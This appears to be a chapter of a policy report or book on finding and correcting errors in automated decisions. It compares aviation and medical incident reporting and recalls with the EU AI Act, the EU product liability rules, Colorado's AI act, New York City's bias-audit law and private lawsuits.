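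On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. The stick shaker started as the aircraft took off from Jakarta, and the captain's speed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully correct, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

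By the four conditions for effective oversight set out earlier, these pilots had the power to intervene and every reason to do so, but they lacked knowledge. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and so many warnings went off that it was hard to tell which procedure to use.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual include the symptoms of a false sensor reading and an instruction to cut off the electric trim and leave it off. Information for the user is the weakest kind of risk control. According to the House committee, an FAA analysis that December estimated that the fleet would have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on an update.

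On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure hit Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The instruction had reached its crew, who seem to have tried to follow it. They talked about the cutout switches, and flight data suggest that they used them. But the nose was already too far down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact the electric trim was working again, which suggests that someone had switched it back on. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and 157 people died.

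Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the grounding in the United States lasted 20 months. The FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the trim among the safety issues the agency needed to resolve. Boeing changed all three. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. An independent team of specialists evaluated the redesign, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes another review, which started with MCAS and quickly widened to the whole flight control system.

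### How one flight's problem reaches the whole fleet

The Lion Air crash had a warning on the aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew got the same false reading from the same sensor and MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The captain eventually used the cutout switches to turn off the trim. He turned it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and finished the flight by hand.

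After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude warnings and a pressure light. The NTSB's account of the conversation includes neither the automatic trim nor the switches. Indonesia's investigators later found that the stick shaker and the procedure the crew had used were also missing from the aircraft's log, so the next crew did not know about them. The captain had landed his own flight safely, but the fault remained. Similarly, Allegheny County's call workers overruled wrong risk scores without finding the glitch that caused them.

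Aviation has several ways of getting such information to someone who can act on it. Since 1976 NASA, the US space agency, has run a confidential reporting system for the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. Because NASA does not regulate airlines, people can report their mistakes to a body that cannot punish them. Reporting can also spare them a penalty, whereas a benefits official who queries a computer match loses time needed to meet a case target.

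EU law requires pilots, engineers and other aviation staff to report listed safety events within 72 hours. It protects them from punishment for honest mistakes, but not for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

After a serious aircraft accident, a body separate from the regulator investigates. The NTSB does not write aviation rules or certify aircraft, so it can criticise a regulator without judging its own work. In the 737 MAX case, it criticised assumptions that the FAA had approved and recommended that the FAA apply the lesson to all other large passenger aircraft. The Australian officials who defended Robodebt never faced such an investigator while the scheme was running. The Ombudsman was independent, but an official misled him.

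The drawback of this independence is that investigators can usually only recommend changes. In 2009 Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors and its crew received a series of messages that did not help them find the cause. In 2012 French investigators advised the European regulator to study a dedicated warning for such cases. By February 2019 the recommendation was closed, with the response rated only "partially adequate". A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that existing methods of assessing human error were not very satisfactory. In 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB was still asking for better methods.

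### Faults that nobody reports

Medicine depends more on doctors noticing harm and choosing to report it. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) compared the reactions that researchers found by following patients closely with those that reached official reporting systems. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. Severe reactions can also go largely unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Of 674 episodes over six years, doctors and others reported 4% to the national monitoring programme.

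Medical devices have a similar problem with underreporting. A 2026 meta-analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, estimated that about 45% of health workers had come across harm or a fault involving a device and that about 17% had ever reported one. The figures come from partly different surveys with widely varying results, so the gap between them is approximate.

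In *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, 67% of American physicians surveyed said they were likely to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and devices, about a probable adverse event. Only 49% expected the same of an average colleague, which may better reflect what physicians actually do. Asked why they might not report, 68% said they did not know how and 68% said they lacked time. *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents*, a 2025 study, adds two other reasons, fear of blame and doubt that reporting changes anything.

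Legal deadlines do not solve this problem. According to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, device manufacturers have ten days to report a fatal incident in the EU and 30 in the United States. But a manufacturer can only report incidents it hears about, and much of that information has to come from the same busy doctors.

Even sparse reports can reveal a fault if the harm is unusual. Twenty cases of a rare liver failure among people taking one new drug would alarm a regulator even if doctors had reported only a tenth of them. Reports are a much poorer guide to how common a harm is. Sixty reports would point to 1,000 reactions if doctors report 6% of cases, but to 500 if they report 12%. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that the true share is unknown and may differ between drugs. Appeals against automated decisions are a similarly poor guide to how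 common harm is.

### Recalls and the companies that start them

A recall reaches people who never complained. The company may take the product back or correct it where it is. An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, notify the owners and offer a free remedy. Owners still have to bring the car in, and NHTSA has estimated that about a quarter of recalled vehicles never get repaired.

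Software updates over the internet largely remove that last obstacle, but the repair may still be inadequate. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla's remedy was a software update that added more alerts and checks on the driver. Four months later, after further crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

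The recall system also relies heavily on companies to admit their own faults. Some General Motors staff knew about a faulty ignition switch for around a decade before the company recalled the cars in 2014. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

US medical device regulation relies heavily on manufacturers to find problems and recall products. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 3,934 device recalls between October 2019 and September 2024 (*Medical Device Recalls*, 2025). Manufacturers identified the problem in 96% of them, and the FDA in most of the rest. The FDA can order a recall but has done so only four times, most recently in 1992.

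A high share of voluntary recalls could mean that companies are conscientious, or that the FDA misses what they don't disclose. Both are probably true to some extent. In 2023 an FDA inspector discovered that a warming blanket for hypothermia patients had burned people and that its maker had not reported the burns, although the law requires it. The recall followed in December 2024. ProPublica and other news organisations found that Philips had received thousands of complaints about its breathing machines before recalling them, and had not passed the complaints on to the FDA.

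A recall can also take a long time. After a company has worked to correct or remove a device, the FDA aims to confirm within three months that the company made all reasonable efforts, but it told the GAO that it had too few staff to meet this goal. The GAO recommended that the health department work out how many people the FDA needs.

### Reports and recalls for AI medical devices

AI medical devices offer the closest comparison with automated decisions, because they already fall under a system of reports and recalls. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in the FDA's public database of adverse events. This is a very small number, given that the FDA receives two to four million reports a year about all devices.

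Most of the 943 reports concerned two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. These were not necessarily the most dangerous products. Their makers may have been more diligent about reporting, and we cannot calculate failure rates because nobody knows how often people used each device. Another product, which sends alarms from heart monitors to staff elsewhere, had only two reports, both of an alarm that failed to reach the right person.

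The reports also lacked basic information. None gave the location of the event, 73% did not say whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. These gaps were larger than in reports on medical devices in general. The database listed two deaths, but according to the written descriptions, the device was not to blame in either case.

Better forms could fix some of this, but Babic and colleagues also point out that the system collects reports about individual patients, while many AI faults appear only across a group. Suppose a device predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, and only 30 of them have it. The device is miscalibrated, but no single doctor would notice, because an 80% prediction should be wrong for one patient in five anyway. A device can also perform well on average but badly for one ethnic group without causing any event that someone has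 to report. Doctors who find a tool useless may just ignore it without filing a report.

Recalls present a similar picture. The available studies find that manufacturers have recalled roughly one AI device in twenty.

| Study | AI devices studied | Devices recalled | Main finding about recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 43% came within a year of clearance |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 75% involved software |
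| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | About half of the recalled devices had no matching safety report |

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 182 recalls of 60 AI-enabled devices. The share of recalls within the first year was about twice that reported for all devices cleared by the FDA's usual route. Lee and colleagues think these early recalls more likely reflect weak testing before sale than quick monitoring, since the usual route does not require trials on patients. Devices without published clinical validation had higher odds of a recall. At the end of the study, 59% of the recalls were still unresolved.

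*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives examples of the software faults behind recalls, including wrong drug doses and scans that were lost or assigned to several patients. Someone can notice conventional bugs like these in a single case, but is much less likely to notice poor performance for a particular group that way.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched the FDA's database and safety notices from 18 European countries for reports on 43 recalled devices, and found none for 22 of them. Some matches may have failed because a report used a different product name, and some devices may never have been sold in Europe. Companies may also have found faults in their own tests before anyone was hurt, which would be a good result. Even so, a regulator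 who had watched only these two sources would have had no warning of problems with about half of the recalled devices.

The low recall rate is weak evidence that AI devices are safe, because it includes only the faults that someone found and a company chose to act on.

### A study that need not change the decision

Aviation's hazard assessment has faults, but it can force a change. If Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation as catastrophic, it could not have let the failure of a single sensor cause one. In environmental impact assessment, finding a problem often creates no duty to fix it.

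Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court considered a ski resort that was planned on national forest land in Washington State and threatened a herd of mule deer. The Court held that the law requires agencies to follow a process but doesn't dictate what they decide. Under this law, the Forest Service could have approved the resort after properly studying its effects, even if the whole herd were lost.

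In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court also told judges to defer more to agencies on what a study has to cover. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. The agency's study was more than 3,600 pages long, and the Court ruled that the agency did not have to assess the additional drilling and refining that the railway might lead to. A study can therefore meet the legal requirements without covering the effect that opponents care about most.

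Assessments do change some projects. Planners may drop a bad route before the public sees it, and opponents can use the published facts to campaign or negotiate. Such effects are hard to measure because a harm avoided early never appears in the final study. The facts matter most when another law sets a limit. The Endangered Species Act, for example, can stop a dam if a study shows that it would wipe out a protected species. AI law has borrowed heavily from this kind of regulation, and Kaminski warns in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* that AI law takes on its known problems as well.

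### Where the comparison fails

The fewer traces a decision leaves, the fewer errors a reporting system will find. A crashed aircraft leaves wreckage, a passenger list and a flight recorder, but a job applicant whom software wrongly rejects gets a polite email or nothing, and the employer sees only the people it hired. Some automated decisions leave a trace, as when thousands of parents phoned HMRC because their money had stopped. But even life-threatening drug reactions mostly go unreported, so someone has to search for errors, for instance by re-deciding a random sample of rejected applications.

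Agreeing on what to count is also harder for AI decisions. A crash is clearly a failure, but hiring often has no agreed right answer. A system can also violate someone's rights without changing the outcome. If a lender's system marks a woman down for her nationality, but her income was too low for the loan anyway, she has been discriminated against without losing money, so a register of financial losses would not include her.

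An AI system's errors can fall mostly on one group, whereas passengers on the same aircraft share its risk much more equally. Suppose a hiring system makes 20 serious errors among 10,000 applicants, an error rate of 0.2%. If all 20 affect the 200 blind applicants who use a screen reader, the rate for that group is 10%. A risk assessor who looks only at the overall rate might find it acceptable.

The incentives to find and fix errors also differ. Pilots can die in a crash they fail to prevent, and the airline loses an aircraft and many customers. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a nursing home saves money unless the patient appeals. Manufacturers identify 96% of the problems that lead to medical device recalls, but it would be unwise to expect a company that profits from its errors to be as candid.

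Recalls and accident investigations deal with products that fail to work as they should. Dutch officials applied the all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefit as they and the courts understood the law, so the rule was not a malfunction. An engineer checking the software against its specification could have found the discriminatory use of nationality but no fault with the all-or-nothing rule, which did most of the damage.

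## Do impact assessments, incident reports and liability rules for AI fill the gap?

Lawmakers have unevenly copied the safeguards for aircraft and medicines into AI law. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Kaminski compared the GDPR, the first draft of the EU AI Act, a US congressional bill, a Washington State bill, and a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards institute. She found that all five rely mainly on organisations studying and reducing their own risks.

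### Risk regulation "lite"

Kaminski calls this approach risk regulation "lite". Its central tool is the impact assessment, usually written by the company or agency that builds or uses the system. Bans are rare, and none of the five has a true licensing scheme, in which a regulator must approve a system before anyone uses it. Most make little use of monitoring or recalls, and few let people contest a decision.

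She argues that risk regulation has known weaknesses. Regulators who take this approach usually assume that people will use a technology and look for ways to fix it. An agency assessing a fraud-detection system would look for ways to reduce false matches, but might never ask whether a match should be enough to stop someone's benefit.

Risk regulation also works best on harms that people can count. Engineers can measure how often a pump delivers the wrong dose, but whether a hiring system is fair depends on how one defines fairness. A technical team that chooses a definition makes a policy decision, and few outsiders will notice. Risk analysts assess harm across whole populations, so their averages can hide severe harm to a few people.

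A successful lawsuit can compensate people harmed by AI, which an impact assessment does not do. The ruling also shows other companies which precautions a court considers inadequate. Kaminski warns that without such rulings, standards for precautions may stop developing. Regulators can update the standards in consultation with companies, but the companies may then gain too much influence over their own rules.

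The difficulty is partly that lawmakers use the same words for different things. Kaminski identifies four models of risk regulation, and the last column of the table shows how each applies to a person harmed by an automated decision.

| Model | Origin | Purpose | What it offers the person harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | US agencies, 1960s to 1980s | Measure harms and weigh them against benefits | Protection, if someone can measure the harm |
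| Democratic oversight | US environmental law | Let the public examine a project beforehand | Information, but no limit on what the agency decides |
| Allocation by risk | A 2005 British government review | Send inspectors where the risk is highest | A better chance of inspection, if the system ranks as risky |
| Enterprise risk management | Companies' internal practice | Help an organisation manage its own risks | Often nothing visible, because the work stays inside the company |

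These purposes can conflict. A company that must publish its impact assessment may write less candidly about its system's faults, but outsiders can't check an assessment that stays private. The congressional bill tried to combine the two approaches by keeping full reports private and publishing selected information in a database. Most AI rules lean towards private assessment, and Kaminski doubts that companies will reduce risks for the public's benefit when nobody outside can see their assessments.

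### How far the criticism holds

Kaminski accepts that risk regulation may suit AI well enough in many ways. Its main advantage is that it can protect people who would never sue. A job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her cannot bring a claim, but she benefits if the developer tested its CV reader properly before selling it. Kaminski also recognises that AI harms are often hard to trace to a cause, which would make lawsuits difficult and is one reason lawmakers turned to prevention.

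None of the five laws gives companies immunity, so people keep whatever rights to sue they already had. Those rights help with discrimination, which many countries already prohibit, but they help less with ordinary mistakes. An employer that rejects the best applicant because its software misread a date has often broken no law that would entitle the applicant to damages.

The best defence of the EU's approach is that Kaminski was judging the 2021 draft of the AI Act. She thought the draft already had the widest mix of tools, including monitoring and recalls, but criticised its lack of individual rights. The final Act added a fundamental rights assessment, a right to complain and the right to an explanation in Article 86.

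### What the AI Act could detect

Four articles of the Act could bring errors to light. None of them entitles the person affected to a corrected decision or compensation.

| Article | Who acts | What it could detect | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27, rights assessment | Some deployers, before first use | Foreseeable harms to particular groups | Faults that appear only in use |
| 72, monitoring | Developers | Patterns across many deployers | Wrong decisions that leave no trace in the data |
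| 73, serious incidents | Developers, with information from deployers | Injuries and breaches of fundamental rights | Breaches that nobody recognises |
| 85, complaints | Anyone | Faults that affected people, staff or charities notice | Faults hidden from all of them |

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how they will handle complaints. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to assess and price life and health insurance. A private company that uses AI to hire staff for its own warehouse is exempt, although the GDPR often requires it to carry out a separate data protection assessment, which it need not publish.

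Deployers must notify the regulator of the results of an Article 27 assessment, but do not generally have to wait for approval. In its Child Benefit exercise, HMRC already knew that airline data missed cancelled trips and ferry journeys, so an assessment might only have recorded that risk. The duty to update the assessment could have been more useful, because someone would have had to reconsider the risk when staff postponed the payroll check at their workshop.

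Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data about a system's performance throughout its life. This could reveal faults that no single deployer would notice. If a CV reader misreads one date format, an employer may see two odd results a year, while a developer with 500 customers could see 1,000. But the developer will see them only if employers check some rejected CVs and report what they find, because scores and shortlists alone would look normal. The Commission also sought, when it proposed the 2026 amendment, to replace a compulsory template for monitoring plans with guidance, which would give developers more freedom over what they monitor.

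Article 73 covers more kinds of harm than the reporting systems for aircraft and medicines, because it counts breaches of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents. A hiring system that unlawfully rejects women can therefore cause a reportable incident without injuring anyone. Developers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner for deaths and widespread infringements. They must then investigate the incident and correct the system.

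A breach can be reported only once somebody recognises it. Discrimination usually shows up only in a comparison of many applicants, which Article 73 does not require anyone to make. An ordinary mistake, such as reading twelve years of experience as two, may not count as a breach of fundamental rights.

Article 85 lets anyone complain to the regulator about a suspected breach of the Act. The complainant need not be personally affected, so an employee or a charity can report a pattern. The regulator must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a ruling on their own case. The GDPR goes further by requiring a data protection authority to tell complainants the outcome and allowing them to go to court if it does not deal with the complaint.

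The 2026 amendment delays most of this. The rights assessment for Annex III systems is now required from 2 December 2027. The articles on monitoring and incidents have formally applied since August 2026, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems do not yet apply. People can already use the complaints article against practices that the Act bans.

### Which harms the new Product Liability Directive covers

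EU countries must put a new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer, which for AI is usually the developer, without proving carelessness. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it applies only to products that go on the market after the deadline.

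The directive provides compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to mental health. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Its preamble states that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not by themselves lead to liability under the directive.

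A wrongful refusal of a job or loan therefore usually falls outside the directive, because the applicant loses money or an opportunity, or suffers discrimination. A wrongful refusal of medical cover can fall inside or outside it, depending on the harm. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly predicts that a patient can manage at home, and the insurer stops paying for her nursing home. If she goes home, falls and breaks a hip, the directive covers that kind of injury. If she spends €20,000 of her savings to stay, her loss is only economic.

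The patient would still have to link her broken hip to a defect in the software. The developer could reply that the insurer's doctor made the decision, or that the insurer used a planning tool for a purpose it was never meant for. The directive gives her little help against the insurer, since deployers are not normally liable under it unless they have substantially modified the product.

The rules on evidence help people who do have a claim. If they present enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company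 can rebut these presumptions.

These rules address the difficulty the nH Predict plaintiffs had in getting documents. Rejected job and loan applicants would benefit from similar rules, but the directive's rules apply only to the harms it covers.

### The withdrawn directive and collective claims

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which could have helped some of these applicants. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. It covered deployers as well as developers, so if a bank had ignored its duties in using a credit-scoring system, the applicant might not have had to prove that this neglect caused her low score.

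The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. The loss is limited because the proposal would have made existing fault-based claims easier to prove but would not have created a new right to compensation for a lost job or loan. National law would still have decided whether the applicant could recover anything.

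The GDPR is often more promising, because it gives people a right to compensation for both financial and non-financial damage. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that claimants must show damage as well as a breach, but that the damage has no minimum level of seriousness. A job applicant unlawfully rejected by software could claim for distress or the lost chance of a job. She would have to prove the damage, and a court might reasonably award little if she was one of 300 applicants.

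Collective actions can make small claims worth bringing. Under EU rules that have applied since June 2023, approved organisations can seek compensation or an end to unlawful conduct on behalf of consumers, including for breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act. These rules cover borrowers as consumers, though they may not cover job applicants. Some national laws, such as those in the Netherlands, also allow collective damages claims on behalf of people who are not consumers. Collective claims matter even after a regulator has acted. Uber's drivers, for example, receive none of the €825 million fine against the company.

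### Colorado drops the assessments

Colorado has moved away from the model that Kaminski criticises. Its 2024 act would have required deployers to carry out regular impact assessments and to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had discriminated. That act never took effect. The 2026 act that replaced it contains neither duty and instead gives people a right to human review.

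An individual right can help an applicant who knows that something is wrong, whereas an unpublished assessment would not. But a deployer no longer has to look for errors that nobody contests, or report discrimination that it finds. Developers must still tell deployers about a system's *known* limitations and risks, but a developer that tests very little may have fewer to disclose than one that tests thoroughly.

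Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If the attorney general thinks a company can cure a violation, the attorney general must first send it a notice and give it 60 days to do so. The attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The act does not define a cure, so an employer that failed to offer human review might cure the violation by offering it within the 60 days, even though someone else could have the job by then.

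The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about 800 hours a year. If an investigation took 80 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, that time would cover about ten. This somewhat understates the department's capacity, because the act applies for only half of that budget year and the department can also use its existing staff. Even so, the budget suggests that the legislature expected few investigations.

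From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year on how many cases the office brought, how many cure periods it offered and how many companies missed the deadline. These figures would help show whether the system works. The reporting duty is in the same subsection as the cure period, which expires on 1 January 2030, so the act guarantees only two reports.

The act creates no new private right of action, but people can still sue under existing anti-discrimination, consumer protection and product liability law, and complying with the act is no defence. In a discrimination case, the court divides fault between developer and deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. Contract terms that make one company cover liability for the other's discrimination are generally void, so a developer generally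 cannot use its standard contract to shift all the liability to an employer.

Deployers must also keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years. These records could help someone who sues for discrimination. They would be less useful to the warehouse applicant with the misread CV, unless the same error also disproportionately affected a protected group.

### What happened to New York City's bias audits

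Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The notice must tell candidates how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it.

The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

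Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits for 18 employers and notices for 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software and only one may need an audit, but outsiders cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

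A longer search had a similar result. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. It found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software, although much of it may fall outside the law.

The audits they did find were often of little use for judging bias, because 83% of them lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Suppose that 50 more people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53 if the tool rejected them all, or rise to 1.2 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues calculated ranges of this kind and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that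 applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants, including scores from a random number generator. Others pooled data from several employers, which the law allows. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance because it also appears to merge different jobs. In an invented example, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women for warehouse work, and the reverse for office work. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but when the jobs are pooled, the tool has selected 75 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women, which gives a ratio of 1.

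Publishing an honest audit can also expose an employer to a discrimination claim. As Wright and colleagues point out, this puts employers under conflicting pressures. An employer with a poor result may find it safer to decide that the law does not cover its tool.

New York City did little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had identified one problem in 32 published audits, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Enforcement depended on complaints, yet three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement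 action when they wrote.

This may now change. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate and better handling of complaints. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department also has a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, more money and staff, and a research division for complex investigations. These changes could help it find more bad audits, but this law would still give it no power to make an employer repair a biased tool.

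### Should people be able to sue?

Kaminski's argument and New York's experience both strengthen the case for private lawsuits. A regulator with 0.4 of an extra employee will miss most violations, while people who have lost money have a strong reason to sue. Lawsuits can also reveal internal documents, as in the nH Predict case, and win refunds for a whole group, as the Robodebt class action did.

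Existing law supports some claims against developers. Derek Mobley, who had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform, sued the company for discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and the rulings let the case proceed without deciding whether it does.

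Opponents worry that lawsuits can punish companies far out of proportion to the harm. Their best example comes from Illinois, where people can claim $1,000 or $5,000 per violation from companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that each scan of an employee's finger could be a separate violation. White Castle, a restaurant chain, estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. The legislature changed the law in 2024 so that a person can generally recover damages only once.

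The same Illinois law produced a $650 million settlement with Facebook over face recognition, which paid users several hundred dollars each. Few of them would probably have sued on their own for that amount. Fixed damages made the claims worth bringing, and the problem in White Castle's case was how the law counted claims. Limiting damages per person addresses that without removing the right to sue.

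A more difficult objection is that lawsuits discourage companies from looking for faults. If a developer's internal test reveals bias, a claimant's lawyer may later obtain the report, so the developer may prefer not to test. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring the test and allowing lower penalties for companies that correct faults promptly. They should not protect a company that finds a fault and keeps using the system.

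Private lawsuits also help only people who know enough to sue. Someone rejected without explanation has little to show a lawyer, so a right to sue is useful only with notice and disclosure. A public agency can sometimes do better. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained $365,000 for applicants rejected by iTutorGroup, who did not each have to discover the age rule and sue. Private claims seem most valuable as a backup when an agency cannot or will not take a case.

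### Reopening similar cases

A lawsuit or complaint may not help others with the same problem. The AI Act requires developers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that does not meet the Act's requirements, but this does not reopen decisions the system has already influenced. Colorado's human review covers the person who asks for it.

A law could require deployers that confirm an error to find and reopen similar cases. When the reviewer finds that the software turned the warehouse applicant's twelve years into two, the employer would have to ask why. If the software misreads a date format, the employer would search for other applicants who used that format, rescore them and contact those whose result changes.

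The formula for individual errors gives an idea of the potential benefit. In the starting example, the overseer and the appeals process correct 228 of 1,000 wrong decisions, which leaves 772. Suppose all 772 have the same cause, the deployer can find 90% of them, and a new review corrects 70% of those found. The review would then correct another 486, for a total of 714. If only half of the 772 share that cause, the total would be 471. Doubling the share of people who contest would add just 28.

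Similar duties already exist elsewhere. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority tells firms that discover a recurring problem to consider redress for customers who have not complained. After individual complaints exposed errors in state pensions, the UK's pensions department began searching its records in 2021 for others who had been underpaid, and found more than 100,000. Michigan's review of its fraud findings also reached people who had never appealed.

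If the duty began only when a deployer admitted a fault, deployers would avoid admitting any. Australian officials reduced one Robodebt claim to zero but kept averaging other people's incomes. Any reversed decision should therefore require the deployer to look for the cause, even if it settles the case without accepting blame. Some reversals would turn out to result from an isolated mistake or a new document, and the deployer could stop there.

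Deployers can fairly object to the cost of searching years of decisions, but they could start with a random sample and continue only if they find more errors. They would also need the records. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short if a court confirms an error two years later, but Colorado's three years would be long enough.

Reopening old cases can also hurt people. A benefits agency may find overpayments as well as wrongful refusals, and people might stop appealing if a successful appeal could put their neighbours in debt. The duty should therefore allow changes only in favour of the person affected, except in cases of fraud. A wrongful rejection for a job is harder to correct when someone else now holds the job. The employer could offer the applicant an interview for the next vacancy, or compensation for the lost chance.
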